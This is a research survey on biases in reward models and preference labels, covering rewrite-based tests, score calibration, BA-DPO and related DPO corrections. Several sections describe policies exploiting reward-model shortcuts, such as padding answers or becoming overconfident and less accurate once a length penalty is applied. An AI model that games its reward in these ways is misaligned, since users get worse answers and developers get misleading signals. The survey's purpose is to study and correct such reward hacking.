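Both studies need a list of suspect attributes. *RewardExplainer*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), generates the list automatically. A language model reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes reasons for the difference in score, such as "restates the user's situation". A second model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If both scores move as predicted, the reason counts as confirmed, and the researchers train the first model to propose more reasons like it. On one reward model, this training raised the share of confirmed reasons to 48%, compared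 with 36% for GPT-4o.

The method identified six suspect habits from 50 pairs, including padding, polished wording, and mentioning uses that nobody had asked about. GPT-4o then added these habits to rejected answers, much as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. That study also retrained the same reward models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, a control that the other two studies could have used. Each cell in the table gives the scores of the original model, the control, and the model retrained on the targeted pairs, in that order.

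| Reward model | Resistance to superficial tricks (RewardHackBench) | Resistance to bias (JudgeBiasBench) | General ability (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On the first test, ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of the improvement. On the second test, the targeted pairs contributed more for the two older reward models but added very little for Skywork, which was the strongest to begin with.

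### What else a rewrite changes

A language model that rewrites an answer usually changes more than it should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem with film reviews in *RATE*. They wanted to measure how beginning a review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, an effect that should be zero. They misspelled 30% of the words in the reviews that began with a vowel.

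One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would make an opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o change the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has spelling mistakes, so comparing the two gives the correct effect of zero.

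The double rewrite gives an unbiased average if the incidental changes are equally likely in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. The first condition may not fully hold for length, because a model may drop details when it shortens an answer and invent some when it lengthens one.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. Some apparent length bias may therefore come from other differences between the answers.

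Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites for their test pairs but not for their training pairs. In the training pairs, the chosen answer is an original and the rejected one is GPT-4o's rewrite, as in the pairs from *RewardExplainer*. A reward model could lower its loss on such pairs by learning to give lower scores to GPT-4o's style of rewriting, whatever the attribute. Rewriting the chosen answers too, without adding the attribute, would remove this clue.

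### Subtracting the bias from finished scores

The cheapest correction leaves the labels and the reward model as they are. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is a sum:

score = true reward + bias(length)

One method estimates length bias from the average score of answers of about the same length. In practice, it fits a smooth curve through all the scores, giving more weight to answers of nearby length, and subtracts the curve from the scores. This takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers. Methods that learn a bias parameter during training have to fit the model again.

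Suppose a 900-character answer scores 1.5 and a 300-character answer scores 1.2. The average score is 1.6 for 900-character answers and 1.0 for 300-character answers. Subtracting the average for its length from each score leaves the long answer at −0.1 and the short one at 0.2, so the long answer goes from leading by 0.3 to trailing by 0.3.

This reversal is correct only if long and short answers are equally good on average, which is the method's central assumption. If 900-character answers really are better by 0.4 on average, only 0.2 of the 0.6 difference is bias, and the long answer should still win by 0.1. For such cases, the method includes a constant that controls how much of the curve to subtract. In this example it should be one third, but there is no way to determine that from the scores.

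Across 33 reward models, the method raised RewardBench scores by up to 3.1 points on average, while a flat penalty per character raised them by a little over 2. Huang, Qiu and colleagues also used the adjusted scores to choose training pairs for DPO. With Llama 3 and the FsfairX reward model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.8% with the original scores, 50.0% with the flat penalty and 51.4% with the fitted curve. DPO with the original scores lowered the model's average on eight standard benchmarks from 62.7 to 60.5, while DPO with the fitted curve lowered it only to 61.9. The benchmark result is useful because those tests don't adjust for length, whereas AlpacaEval's adjusted score rests on much the same idea as the correction.

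Averaging over different prompts causes a subtler problem, because the overall level of the scores for each prompt is arbitrary. If a reward model happens to give low scores to every answer on prompts that need long answers, the curve will understate how much the model favours length within a prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a correction based on averages over all prompts may look successful overall and still fail when the reward model has to pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

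Fein and colleagues do their subtraction inside the reward model. They subtract the model's average internal state for concise correct answers from its average for verbose ones, which gives a direction associated with length. Removing that direction from every answer's internal state, just before the model computes the score, eliminates much of the length bias. The same procedure worked for biases involving position and expressions of doubt. It didn't work well for sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models, perhaps because no single direction represents either.

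Their tests also show that newer reward models can be biased against long answers. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older reward model ranked the correct answer higher more often when it was padded. Several newer models did so less often when it was padded, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer higher. Developers had trained these newer models on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A flat penalty on length would make such models worse.

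The researchers also count it as a bias when a reward model prefers a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with an admission of doubt. All five reward models they tested did this. However, the list of suspect habits from He and colleagues includes stating uncertainty in precise figures. A developer who applied both corrections could raise the scores of hedged answers with one and lower them with the other.

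### Confounding and overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe three conditions that must hold before recorded preferences can answer counterfactual questions. One condition, that the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to that pair, is usually safe to assume, but the other two often fail.

The first of these is that the answers a person sees must be unrelated to what that person values, or the comparison is confounded. This condition can fail when users write their own prompts, as they do in many systems that collect preferences. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions and receive answers full of jargon, and they may well like jargon more than other people do. Suppose experts choose the technical answer over the plain one 70% of the time and everyone else does so 30% of the time. If experts supply 90% of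 the comparisons between technical and plain answers, the technical answer wins 66% of them. If each group supplied half of the comparisons, it would win 50%.

A developer who knew who the experts were could estimate the preference within each group and combine the results in the right proportions. But this requires overlap, meaning that each group must judge some answers of every kind. If only experts see technical answers, the developer can't learn what other people think of those answers by collecting more of the same data.

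Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons. In one part of the dataset, annotators wrote ordinary requests and judged helpfulness, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged harmlessness. An extended version adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to provocative prompts. With these labels, the researchers could vary how often the judging criterion matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

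Three reward models were trained with the applicable aim as an input. When the match was 100%, all three did well on familiar combinations but scored below 55% on unfamiliar ones, barely better than guessing. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations improved as the match became looser. A design that discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt helped considerably when the match was strong but imperfect, but it couldn't make up for combinations that were missing altogether.

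Attributes of the answers also need overlap. In a second experiment, the researchers defined a reward that depended one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions, and varied the correlation between these two attributes in the training data. They then tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the two attributes tended to conflict.

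| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test would barely detect the damage, because accuracy in the middle column falls by less than two points. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset these pairs came from.

Length and content are correlated in the same way, since long answers with little content and short answers with a lot of content are both fairly uncommon. Regression has to extrapolate to these combinations, while rewriting answers is an attempt to create them. Neither method removes confounding between annotators and prompts, but a developer could remove it by assigning prompts to annotators at random.

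### When length carries content

The main objection to all these methods is that answers are often longer because they say more. Suppose each extra fact adds 20 words and makes an answer better by 0.1 in log-odds. An answer with four more facts is then 80 words longer and better by 0.4. If the data contain only answers like these, a regression will attribute the whole 0.4 to length, and setting the length difference to zero will remove the value of the facts.

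Bu, Huo and colleagues (*Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, 2025) argue that people reasonably want long answers to some questions and short answers to others. They tested two existing corrections on a dataset of 19,600 comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. One balances the training data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. The other, ODIN, splits the reward into a length part and a quality part and discards the length part. Their own method also splits the reward, but uses the question to set how much of the length part to add back. The table shows how often each reward model disagreed with the annotators.

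| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs the shorter answer won | Pairs the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 38% | 64% | 19% |
| Balanced data | 41% | 37% | 44% |
| ODIN | 42% | 39% | 45% |
| Adjusted to the question | 37% | 47% | 30% |

Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs in the last column by which answer had won, without looking at the question, although they call these pairs "length-sensitive" and present them as questions that call for a long answer. A pair where annotators wrongly chose a padded answer would also be in that column. Any correction that stops a reward model from relying on length will probably do worse there, whether or not the annotators had good reasons for their choices. The rise from 19% to about 45% is therefore weak evidence that the corrections removed something valuable.

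The increase in disagreement over all pairs has a similar weakness, because it is measured against the annotators' own labels. A correction that removed only the annotators' errors would also reduce agreement with those labels. To settle the matter, someone would have to decide in advance which questions need long answers, and experts would have to judge the answers to those questions.

Two other results support the objection better. First, the link between length and human ratings on advice forums varied by topic, and the adjusted reward model's reliance on length followed this variation more closely than ODIN's did. A uniform bias toward length would not vary by topic. Second, the researchers trained policies against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the policy trained against the uncorrected one. The policy from the adjusted reward model won 37% of comparisons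 and lost 28%, even though its answers were shorter. ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the policy from balanced data won 25% and lost 45%. The balanced-data policy's answers were less than half as long as the uncorrected policy's, and probably left out material that readers would want.

### Replacing one shortcut with another

Removing exactly the right amount of length bias can still make the trained policy worse. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give a plain answer, a long one or an overconfident one, and all three are equally good. The reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 0.4. With β at 0.1, training gives the long answer a probability of 73% and the overconfident one 27%. If the developer removes the 0.5 for length, the overconfident answer's probability rises to 96%, because its unchanged score of 0.4 is now the highest.

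In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a real model. They trained the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 against a leading reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge without multiple-choice options. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the shift. The experiment covers only one small policy and one reward model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

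Developers can easily miss this harm because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and the harm appears only in the answers that the policy learns to write. In the example with three answers, such a test would show that the weight on length had fallen to zero and the weight on confidence had not changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or goes too far. This holds even if the test includes the true reward of every answer in the set.

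They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward model, or using it to pick the best of many answers from each. The developer should then measure changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough such evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. A similar side effect may explain why the retrained successor to FsfairX favoured lists even more than FsfairX did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

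## Fitting a bias parameter for each annotator

Another way to keep annotators' biases out of the scores is to add a bias term for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate these terms from the votes along with the scores. This corrects the bias during training, without rewriting any answers, and also estimates how biased each annotator is.

### A bonus for one attribute

Ferrara and colleagues call their version Bias-Adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO. They built it on BARP, a bias-aware ranking model from 2024. In BARP, each annotator perceives an item's true score plus a personal bonus if the item has a certain attribute:

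log-odds(annotator k prefers A to B) = r(A) − r(B) + θ_k × (δ(A) − δ(B))

Here δ is 1 if an item has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k is annotator k's bonus, or penalty if negative. The bonus affects a vote only when one item has the attribute and the other doesn't. Otherwise it cancels, and the vote depends on quality alone. BARP estimates the scores and bonuses jointly by maximum likelihood.

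The bonus that BARP adds matters less when one item is much better than the other. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) had instead proposed factorBT, in which an annotator judges quality on some tasks and on the rest reacts only to an irrelevant feature, such as position on the screen. Suppose that under either model the item with the attribute wins 60% of the votes when quality is equal. If the other item is better by 3 in log-odds, the item with the attribute wins 7% of the votes under BARP, and 24% under factorBT if the annotator judges quality four times in five and otherwise always picks the item with the attribute. BARP seems a better description of a reader who is impressed by length but still recognises a much better answer, while factorBT is closer to someone who sometimes clicks without reading.

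### The loss

BA-DPO replaces the item scores with the policy, as DPO does. In DPO's loss, −log σ(u), the quantity u is the gap between the scores that the policy implies for the chosen and the rejected answer. BA-DPO adds the annotator's bonus to this gap:

loss = −log σ( u + θ_k × (δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)) )

The constant Z still cancels because the bonus is added to the reward. Training adjusts the policy and the bonuses together, and the developer then keeps only the policy. If every θ_k is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's.

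The bonus changes how much the policy learns from each vote. A vote's effect on the policy is proportional to a weight, σ(−u − b), where b is the bonus term in the loss. At the start of training u is 0, so every vote in ordinary DPO, which has no bonus, has a weight of 0.50. If an annotator's θ is 1, her vote for a long answer over a short one has a weight of 0.27, since her bias already explains much of it, while a vote for the short answer has a weight of 0.73.

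Suppose long and short answers are equally good, but the long ones win 73 of 100 votes. Under DPO, the 73 votes for length outweigh the 27 against it, and the policy starts to write longer answers. With θ at 1, the two groups of votes each have a total weight of 19.7, in opposite directions, so the policy gets no net push toward length. Training finds this value of θ automatically, because θ stops changing exactly when the two weights are equal.

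An earlier method, R-DPO, uses a loss of the same form, but the developer sets the bonus by hand. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) to u. With α at 0.005 per token, an answer 200 tokens longer gets a bonus of 1. They found that DPO exaggerates a small difference in length. In Anthropic's public comparisons, chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but policies trained on them with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as either.

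### What the votes determine

Suppose two annotators judge the same pair, a long answer and a short one. The first favours the long answer at log-odds of 1.5, so she would pick it 82% of the time, and the second favours it at 0.9, or 71%. Many combinations of quality and bias fit these votes equally well:

| Long answer's lead in quality | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias |
|---|---|---|
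| −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

In every row, the lead plus the first bias is 1.5, and the lead plus the second bias is 0.9. The votes therefore determine the difference between the two biases, which is always 0.6, but not their shared level. In the first row, both annotators overrate length so much that they prefer the worse answer, while in the last row the second annotator slightly underrates it.

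Collecting votes on more pairs can't separate a bias that all annotators share from the real quality of long answers. If every long answer's score rises by 0.7 and every annotator's bias falls by 0.7, all the predicted votes stay the same. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the bias terms introduce no other ambiguity if the annotators are connected. Two annotators are linked if they judged at least one pair in common where only one answer had the attribute, and the annotators are connected if chains of these links join them all. If one annotator read only medical answers and the other only poems, even the 0.6 difference between their biases would be uncertain, because the real advantage of long answers might be larger in medicine than in poetry. Assigning pairs at random normally produces enough links.

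The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has a similar requirement. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the model's scores are identifiable if comparisons connect all the items and one constraint fixes the scores' overall level, such as requiring them to sum to zero. That level doesn't affect the trained policy, but the level left open in BA-DPO does. With β at 0.1, raising the long answer's lead from 0.3 to 1.0 multiplies the policy's odds of giving it by about 1,100.

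The theorem also guarantees that the loss is convex in the scores and biases, so their estimates can't get stuck at a local optimum, as the Dawid–Skene model's can. The guarantee doesn't extend to the weights of the neural network that produces the scores. However, an annotator who picked the attribute every time she had the choice gets an infinite bias. BA-DPO doesn't put a prior on the biases, which would prevent this.

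### Choosing the shared level

By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it is in the reference policy's answers. Training starts from the reference policy with all biases at zero. The biases have a much higher learning rate than the policy, so they account for most of the shared preference before the policy has changed much.

This default depends on the speed of training, because changing the shared level doesn't change the loss. In one check with a small model, Ferrara and colleagues raised the policy's learning rate fourfold. The estimated bias hardly changed, but the share of DPO's shift that BA-DPO removed fell from 93% to 72% for one attribute and from 84% to 55% for another. A developer who uses the method on a new model would have to tune the learning rates carefully, and couldn't tell from the votes whether the tuning was right.

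The alternative is to state a target rate. Moving the attribute from a rate p to a target t requires a change in its reward of

c = β × (log-odds of t − log-odds of p)

For example, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on deliberately biased votes signed its answers with a woman's name 96.7% of the time (log-odds of 3.38). With β at 0.1, lowering the rate to 50% requires changing the implicit reward for a woman's name by −0.34. The new policy fits the votes equally well if every annotator's bias rises by 0.34.

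Ferrara and colleagues tried this on a smaller DPO-trained model with the same problem. They copied answers the model had written, changing only the name, and trained the model with a fixed bonus and no annotators' votes. The first attempt lowered the rate only to 74%, instead of 50%. After they adjusted the bonus, the rate averaged 50% over three runs.

They regard the choice of level as normative, so they recommend involving the people it affects. For names, an even split is at least a defensible target. They see no comparable fair value for length or formatting and consider the reference policy the only sensible standard for these. But the reference policy isn't neutral either. In their experiments, they first trained it to imitate the answer most annotators chose in each pair, so on real data it may have learned some of the annotators' preference for length. Keeping its average length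 would then preserve that part of the bias.

### Planted biases

To test whether BA-DPO removes a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 pairs of answers and added signatures to most of them. The first names in the signatures came from published lists of names that signal a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated annotators, divided into three groups, voted on the pairs. On average, they favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans by about 1 in log-odds each. All three groups favoured women's names to a similar degree, but one group disfavoured names common among Black Americans.

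They compared BA-DPO with ordinary DPO and Group-DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) describes Group-DRO as minimising the worst loss over a set of predefined groups. In practice, training gives more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. The table shows the probability, in percent, that each policy assigned to the favoured kinds of name. BA-DPO appears twice, once with a single bias for all annotators and once with each annotator's bias modelled as a shared average plus an individual difference.

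| Method | Qwen (0.5B), women's names | Qwen, Black-associated names | Llama (8B), women's names | Llama, Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.8 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 96.4 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 98.6 |
| BA-DPO, one bias | 54.9 | 60.8 | 49.2 | 55.5 |
| BA-DPO, individual biases | 54.2 | 59.5 | 49.1 | 55.2 |
| Group-DRO | 92.7 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 90.4 |

BA-DPO removed 81–95% of DPO's shift, and a separate reward model scored its answers about as highly as DPO's after the signatures were removed. Group-DRO removed only 4–18%. If every group picks the same kind of name 73% of the time, giving some groups more weight leaves the overall rate at 73%. EM-DPO, which trains a separate policy for each type of annotator it finds, also left the preference for women's names almost intact. It put at least 54 of the 60 annotators into one type.

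The favoured names were still somewhat too common, especially in the smaller model. With β at 0.1, a remaining preference of 0.04 in log-odds is enough to raise a rate from 52% to 61%.

The test also favours BA-DPO, because Ferrara and colleagues generated the votes with the same formula that the method assumes. It shows that BA-DPO can recover a bias of that form, but not that people's biases have that form.

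The measured success also depends on whether one counts probabilities or written names. The table reports the probabilities over all 89 first names, but users see only the name that the model writes. The smaller reference policy wrote a Black-associated name in 79% of its signatures, because the sampling procedure drops less likely options and happened to favour these names. This share rose to 100% after DPO and 91% after BA-DPO with a single bias. By this count, BA-DPO removed a little under half of the shift toward these names and about two thirds of the shift toward women's names. Ferrara and colleagues prefer the probabilities because a few names dominate the samples. That is a good reason to compare methods by probabilities, but a developer would care about the written names too.

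### Why individual biases matter so little

The two versions of BA-DPO produced almost the same policies, even though one had sixty extra parameters for each attribute. The estimates for individual annotators were accurate, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted biases, and they predicted new votes as well as the planted biases did. But the policy has no information about who cast each vote, so it can reflect only the bias that annotators share, and the votes don't determine the level of that shared bias.

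Giving every annotator a completely free parameter, as BARP does, worked much worse than either version. On real votes from MultiPref's 227 annotators, it removed only 17% of the length that DPO had added. Each parameter changed only when its own annotator's votes came up in training, so the average rose too slowly. When Ferrara and colleagues assigned the votes to annotators at random, it still removed 16%, so the problem came from how they had set up the parameters, and knowing the annotators' identities didn't help. Estimating the shared average as a separate parameter solved the problem because every relevant vote then updated it.

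A single bias parameter can work even when a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, but it may underestimate the average bias when annotators disagree. Suppose two thirds of annotators favour an attribute by 2 in log-odds and the rest oppose it by 1, so the average bias is 1. When two answers are equally good, the one with the attribute gets 68% of the votes, so a single parameter fitted to those votes would be about 0.74.

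### Length bias in real votes

After removing ties from MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues had 30,847 votes. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. This threshold left 41% of the votes on pairs of similar length, and the method needs these pairs to learn about quality. On the remaining pairs, the longer answer won 73% of the votes, or 0.99 in log-odds. The log-odds changed little with the threshold, rising from 0.91 at a ratio of 1.25 to 1.05 at a ratio of 3. That suggests a fixed bonus for being clearly longer describes these votes better than R-DPO's bonus, which grows with every token.

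The comparison also included SamPO, which Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. They argue that DPO's loss depends on length even when the labels are fine, because it adds up a term for every token. If each token contributes 0.02, a 300-token answer totals 6 and a 100-token answer totals 2. SamPO samples 100 tokens from the longer answer, so both total 2.

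Average length alone can't show whether a correction was too weak or too strong, since some questions need long answers. Ferrara and colleagues also measured how well each policy's implicit reward predicted votes kept out of training. Their "held-out gap" is the accuracy on pairs that differ in length minus the accuracy on pairs that don't. A policy that has absorbed the annotators' length bias should predict their votes better when the lengths differ. The table gives average answer length in tokens and the gap in percentage points.

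| Method | Qwen (0.5B), length | Qwen, gap | Llama (8B), length | Llama, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one bias | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, individual biases | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

BA-DPO removed most of the gap and about half of the length that DPO had added. A third model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results. Group-DRO again changed almost nothing. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, contrary to what Lu and colleagues found on other datasets. SamPO also didn't remove the bias, which isn't surprising because sampling tokens doesn't correct for annotators who vote for long answers.

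Ferrara and colleagues interpret R-DPO's negative gap as a sign that it reversed the bias, but zero isn't necessarily the right target, because the votes used to measure the gap are themselves biased. Suppose one answer in each pair is better by 1 in log-odds, the longer answer is better half the time, and annotators add 1 to the log-odds of the longer answer. A policy that always identified the better answer would match 73% of the votes on pairs of similar length. On pairs of different lengths, it would match 88% of the votes when the longer answer was better and 50% when the shorter one was, which averages to 69%. Its gap would be −4 points, about the same as R-DPO's.

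The accuracies are better evidence. Always choosing the longer answer would match 73% of the votes on pairs that differ in length, always choosing the shorter would match 27%, and guessing would match 50%. In a separate set of runs with the smaller model, DPO matched 64%, BA-DPO with one bias 53% and R-DPO 47%. R-DPO therefore does seem to have overcorrected slightly for length, unless the shorter answers really were better more often. At four times the strength it clearly overcorrected, matching only 29% of the votes, and its answers shrank to 138 tokens.

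On pairs of similar length, however, both DPO and BA-DPO matched only 52% of the votes in these runs, so the small model had apparently learned very little about quality from the labels. BA-DPO's low gap shows that it had mostly stopped favouring length, but a policy that had learned nothing about quality would also have a low gap.

It is also hard to say whether the answers got better. A reward model scored the larger BA-DPO policies at 6.1 and the DPO policy at 6.5, but it gave higher scores to longer answers throughout the comparison. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a loss of quality from this bias toward length, and they didn't have people compare the answers.

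### Attributes nobody declared

BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that a developer declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared just the gender signalled by the names, the policy still gave Black-associated names a probability of 98.6%. The correction for women's names was also weaker, removing 28% of the shift instead of about 90%. Race explained most of the votes for names associated with Black women, but the model couldn't account for it because it hadn't been declared. The policy therefore learned to favour those names, which also shifted it towards women's names.

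Correcting for length can likewise leave formatting bias uncorrected or make it worse, as Lamparth and colleagues would predict. Under the strong version of R-DPO, 70% of answers had Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO. When Ferrara and colleagues declared formatting in BA-DPO, the gap fell from 6.6 points to nearly zero in the smaller model and from 6.7 to 3.3 in the larger one. However, DPO had barely increased the use of Markdown, so there was little change in the answers for BA-DPO to correct.

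They tested only length and formatting with real annotators, and software can detect both easily. They found no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and marks answers for gender or ethnicity, so they had to plant those biases. To correct for an attribute such as flattery, BA-DPO would need a reliable way to detect it.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a company could use the individual estimates to flag biased annotators while labelling is still under way, and they recommend treating the estimates as personal data. A company that did this would need to remember that the estimates only compare annotators with each other. In the earlier example, the votes show that the first annotator favours length by 0.6 more than the second, but not which of them is closer to the right answer.

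## Correcting labels with information from outside them

BA-DPO assumes a simple formula for how bias affects votes, but still leaves the shared level of bias undetermined. Without such a formula, people's choices reveal far less about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of the person's irrationality.

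### Any behaviour fits any preference

The proof divides a person into a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. An observer who already knows what she does in every situation looks for a reward function and a planner that together produce this behaviour. Every reward function can be part of such a pair, because there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour and does not depend on the reward function.

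Suppose an annotator always picks the longer answer. At least three accounts predict her labels perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | She picks what she wants |
| Short answers | She picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer answer out of habit |

More labels can't distinguish between these accounts, because the observer could already predict every label. The ambiguity matters when an AI system acts on its guess about the reward function. Whatever the system does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

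Preferring the simplest account of a person's behaviour doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Some absurd accounts are nearly that short, because they add only a line or two of code to a description of the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds. A preference for simplicity also can't rule out the reverse of a sensible account, in which the person hates everything she seems to want. Changing the sign of both the reward function and the planner gives this reversed account, which produces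 the same behaviour and needs a program that is hardly longer.

These proofs assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as taking a maximum, are short. The claim that realistic accounts of people are more complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture, based on the many details about human bias that a realistic account has to include. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the strength of the effect for each product, while a fixed routine would not.

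People nevertheless judge each other's irrationality all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what others want and how rational they are that observation alone can't supply. A weak assumption, that people choose what they prefer more often than not, rules out that the annotator above secretly wants short answers. The Dawid–Skene model needs a similar assumption, that annotators are better than chance on the whole. But such weak assumptions don't determine how much of a preference for length is an error, and a stronger one can do harm if it is wrong, as simulations with the wrong model of bias have shown.

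### Biases that choices cannot reveal

The planners in that proof can be very strange, but *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains even for people who learn sensibly from experience. Its simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds at a fixed rate. After every outcome, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. To choose, she draws one plausible success rate for each option from her beliefs and picks the option with the highest.

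Her only flaw is in what she perceives. She registers a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds at rate μ therefore seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Her choices have the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at the rates ν, so someone who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart, however long they watch. With u at 0.3 and v at 0.8, an option that works 60% of the time seems to work 50% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time seems to work 70% of the time. The user will come to prefer the worse option, and an observer who trusts her choices will conclude that it is the better one.

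Biechy and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. Classifiers trained on 10,000 choice histories from each type of user identified the biased users 50% of the time, the same as guessing. An observer who could also see the real outcomes learned which users were biased, so the theorem applies only when outcomes are hidden. It also covers only misperception that stays constant. An annotator who compares two answers once isn't learning from outcomes, but the developer has a similar problem, because they can't tell from a label how good the answers were.

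An observer can sometimes learn more by interfering, for instance by making an option fail on purpose and watching whether the user abandons it. Whether this works depends on the bias:

| Bias | Watching choices | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Constant misperception that never turns a failure into a success (v = 0) | Can't reveal it | Can't reveal it |
| Constant misperception that sometimes does (v above 0) | Can't reveal it | Gives some evidence, but nobody has worked out how much |
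| Confirmation bias, which discounts failures more as confidence grows | Unknown | Can reveal it if the user is already confident enough |

The first row is the most discouraging because a user who overlooks a quarter of all successes behaves like an unbiased user whose options succeed three quarters as often. Forcing a failure doesn't distinguish them, since both see it as a failure.

### Test questions for annotators

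Many annotation projects mix in test questions, which are pairs with a known answer. The developer accepts this small set of answers, called trusted labels, as correct and uses them to check the other labels. For preference data, it is hard to find any pairs with a known answer.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to choose the golden questions. They rank pairs by how far the model's predicted preference is from 50% and keep the most certain ones. On the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's prediction matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. They suggest that experts then filter the selected pairs.

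In a trial of the questions, 90 online workers each judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were test questions. For half the workers, the test questions looked like the others. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction, such as to select the second response. The table shows average accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

| Type of test question | Workers who passed | Workers who failed |
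|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

In both groups, workers who passed did better than those who didn't. The gap was four points wider for the questions that looked like the others, but with 45 workers in each group and seven pairs per worker, this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers offered everyone a bonus for passing, so the study doesn't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work.

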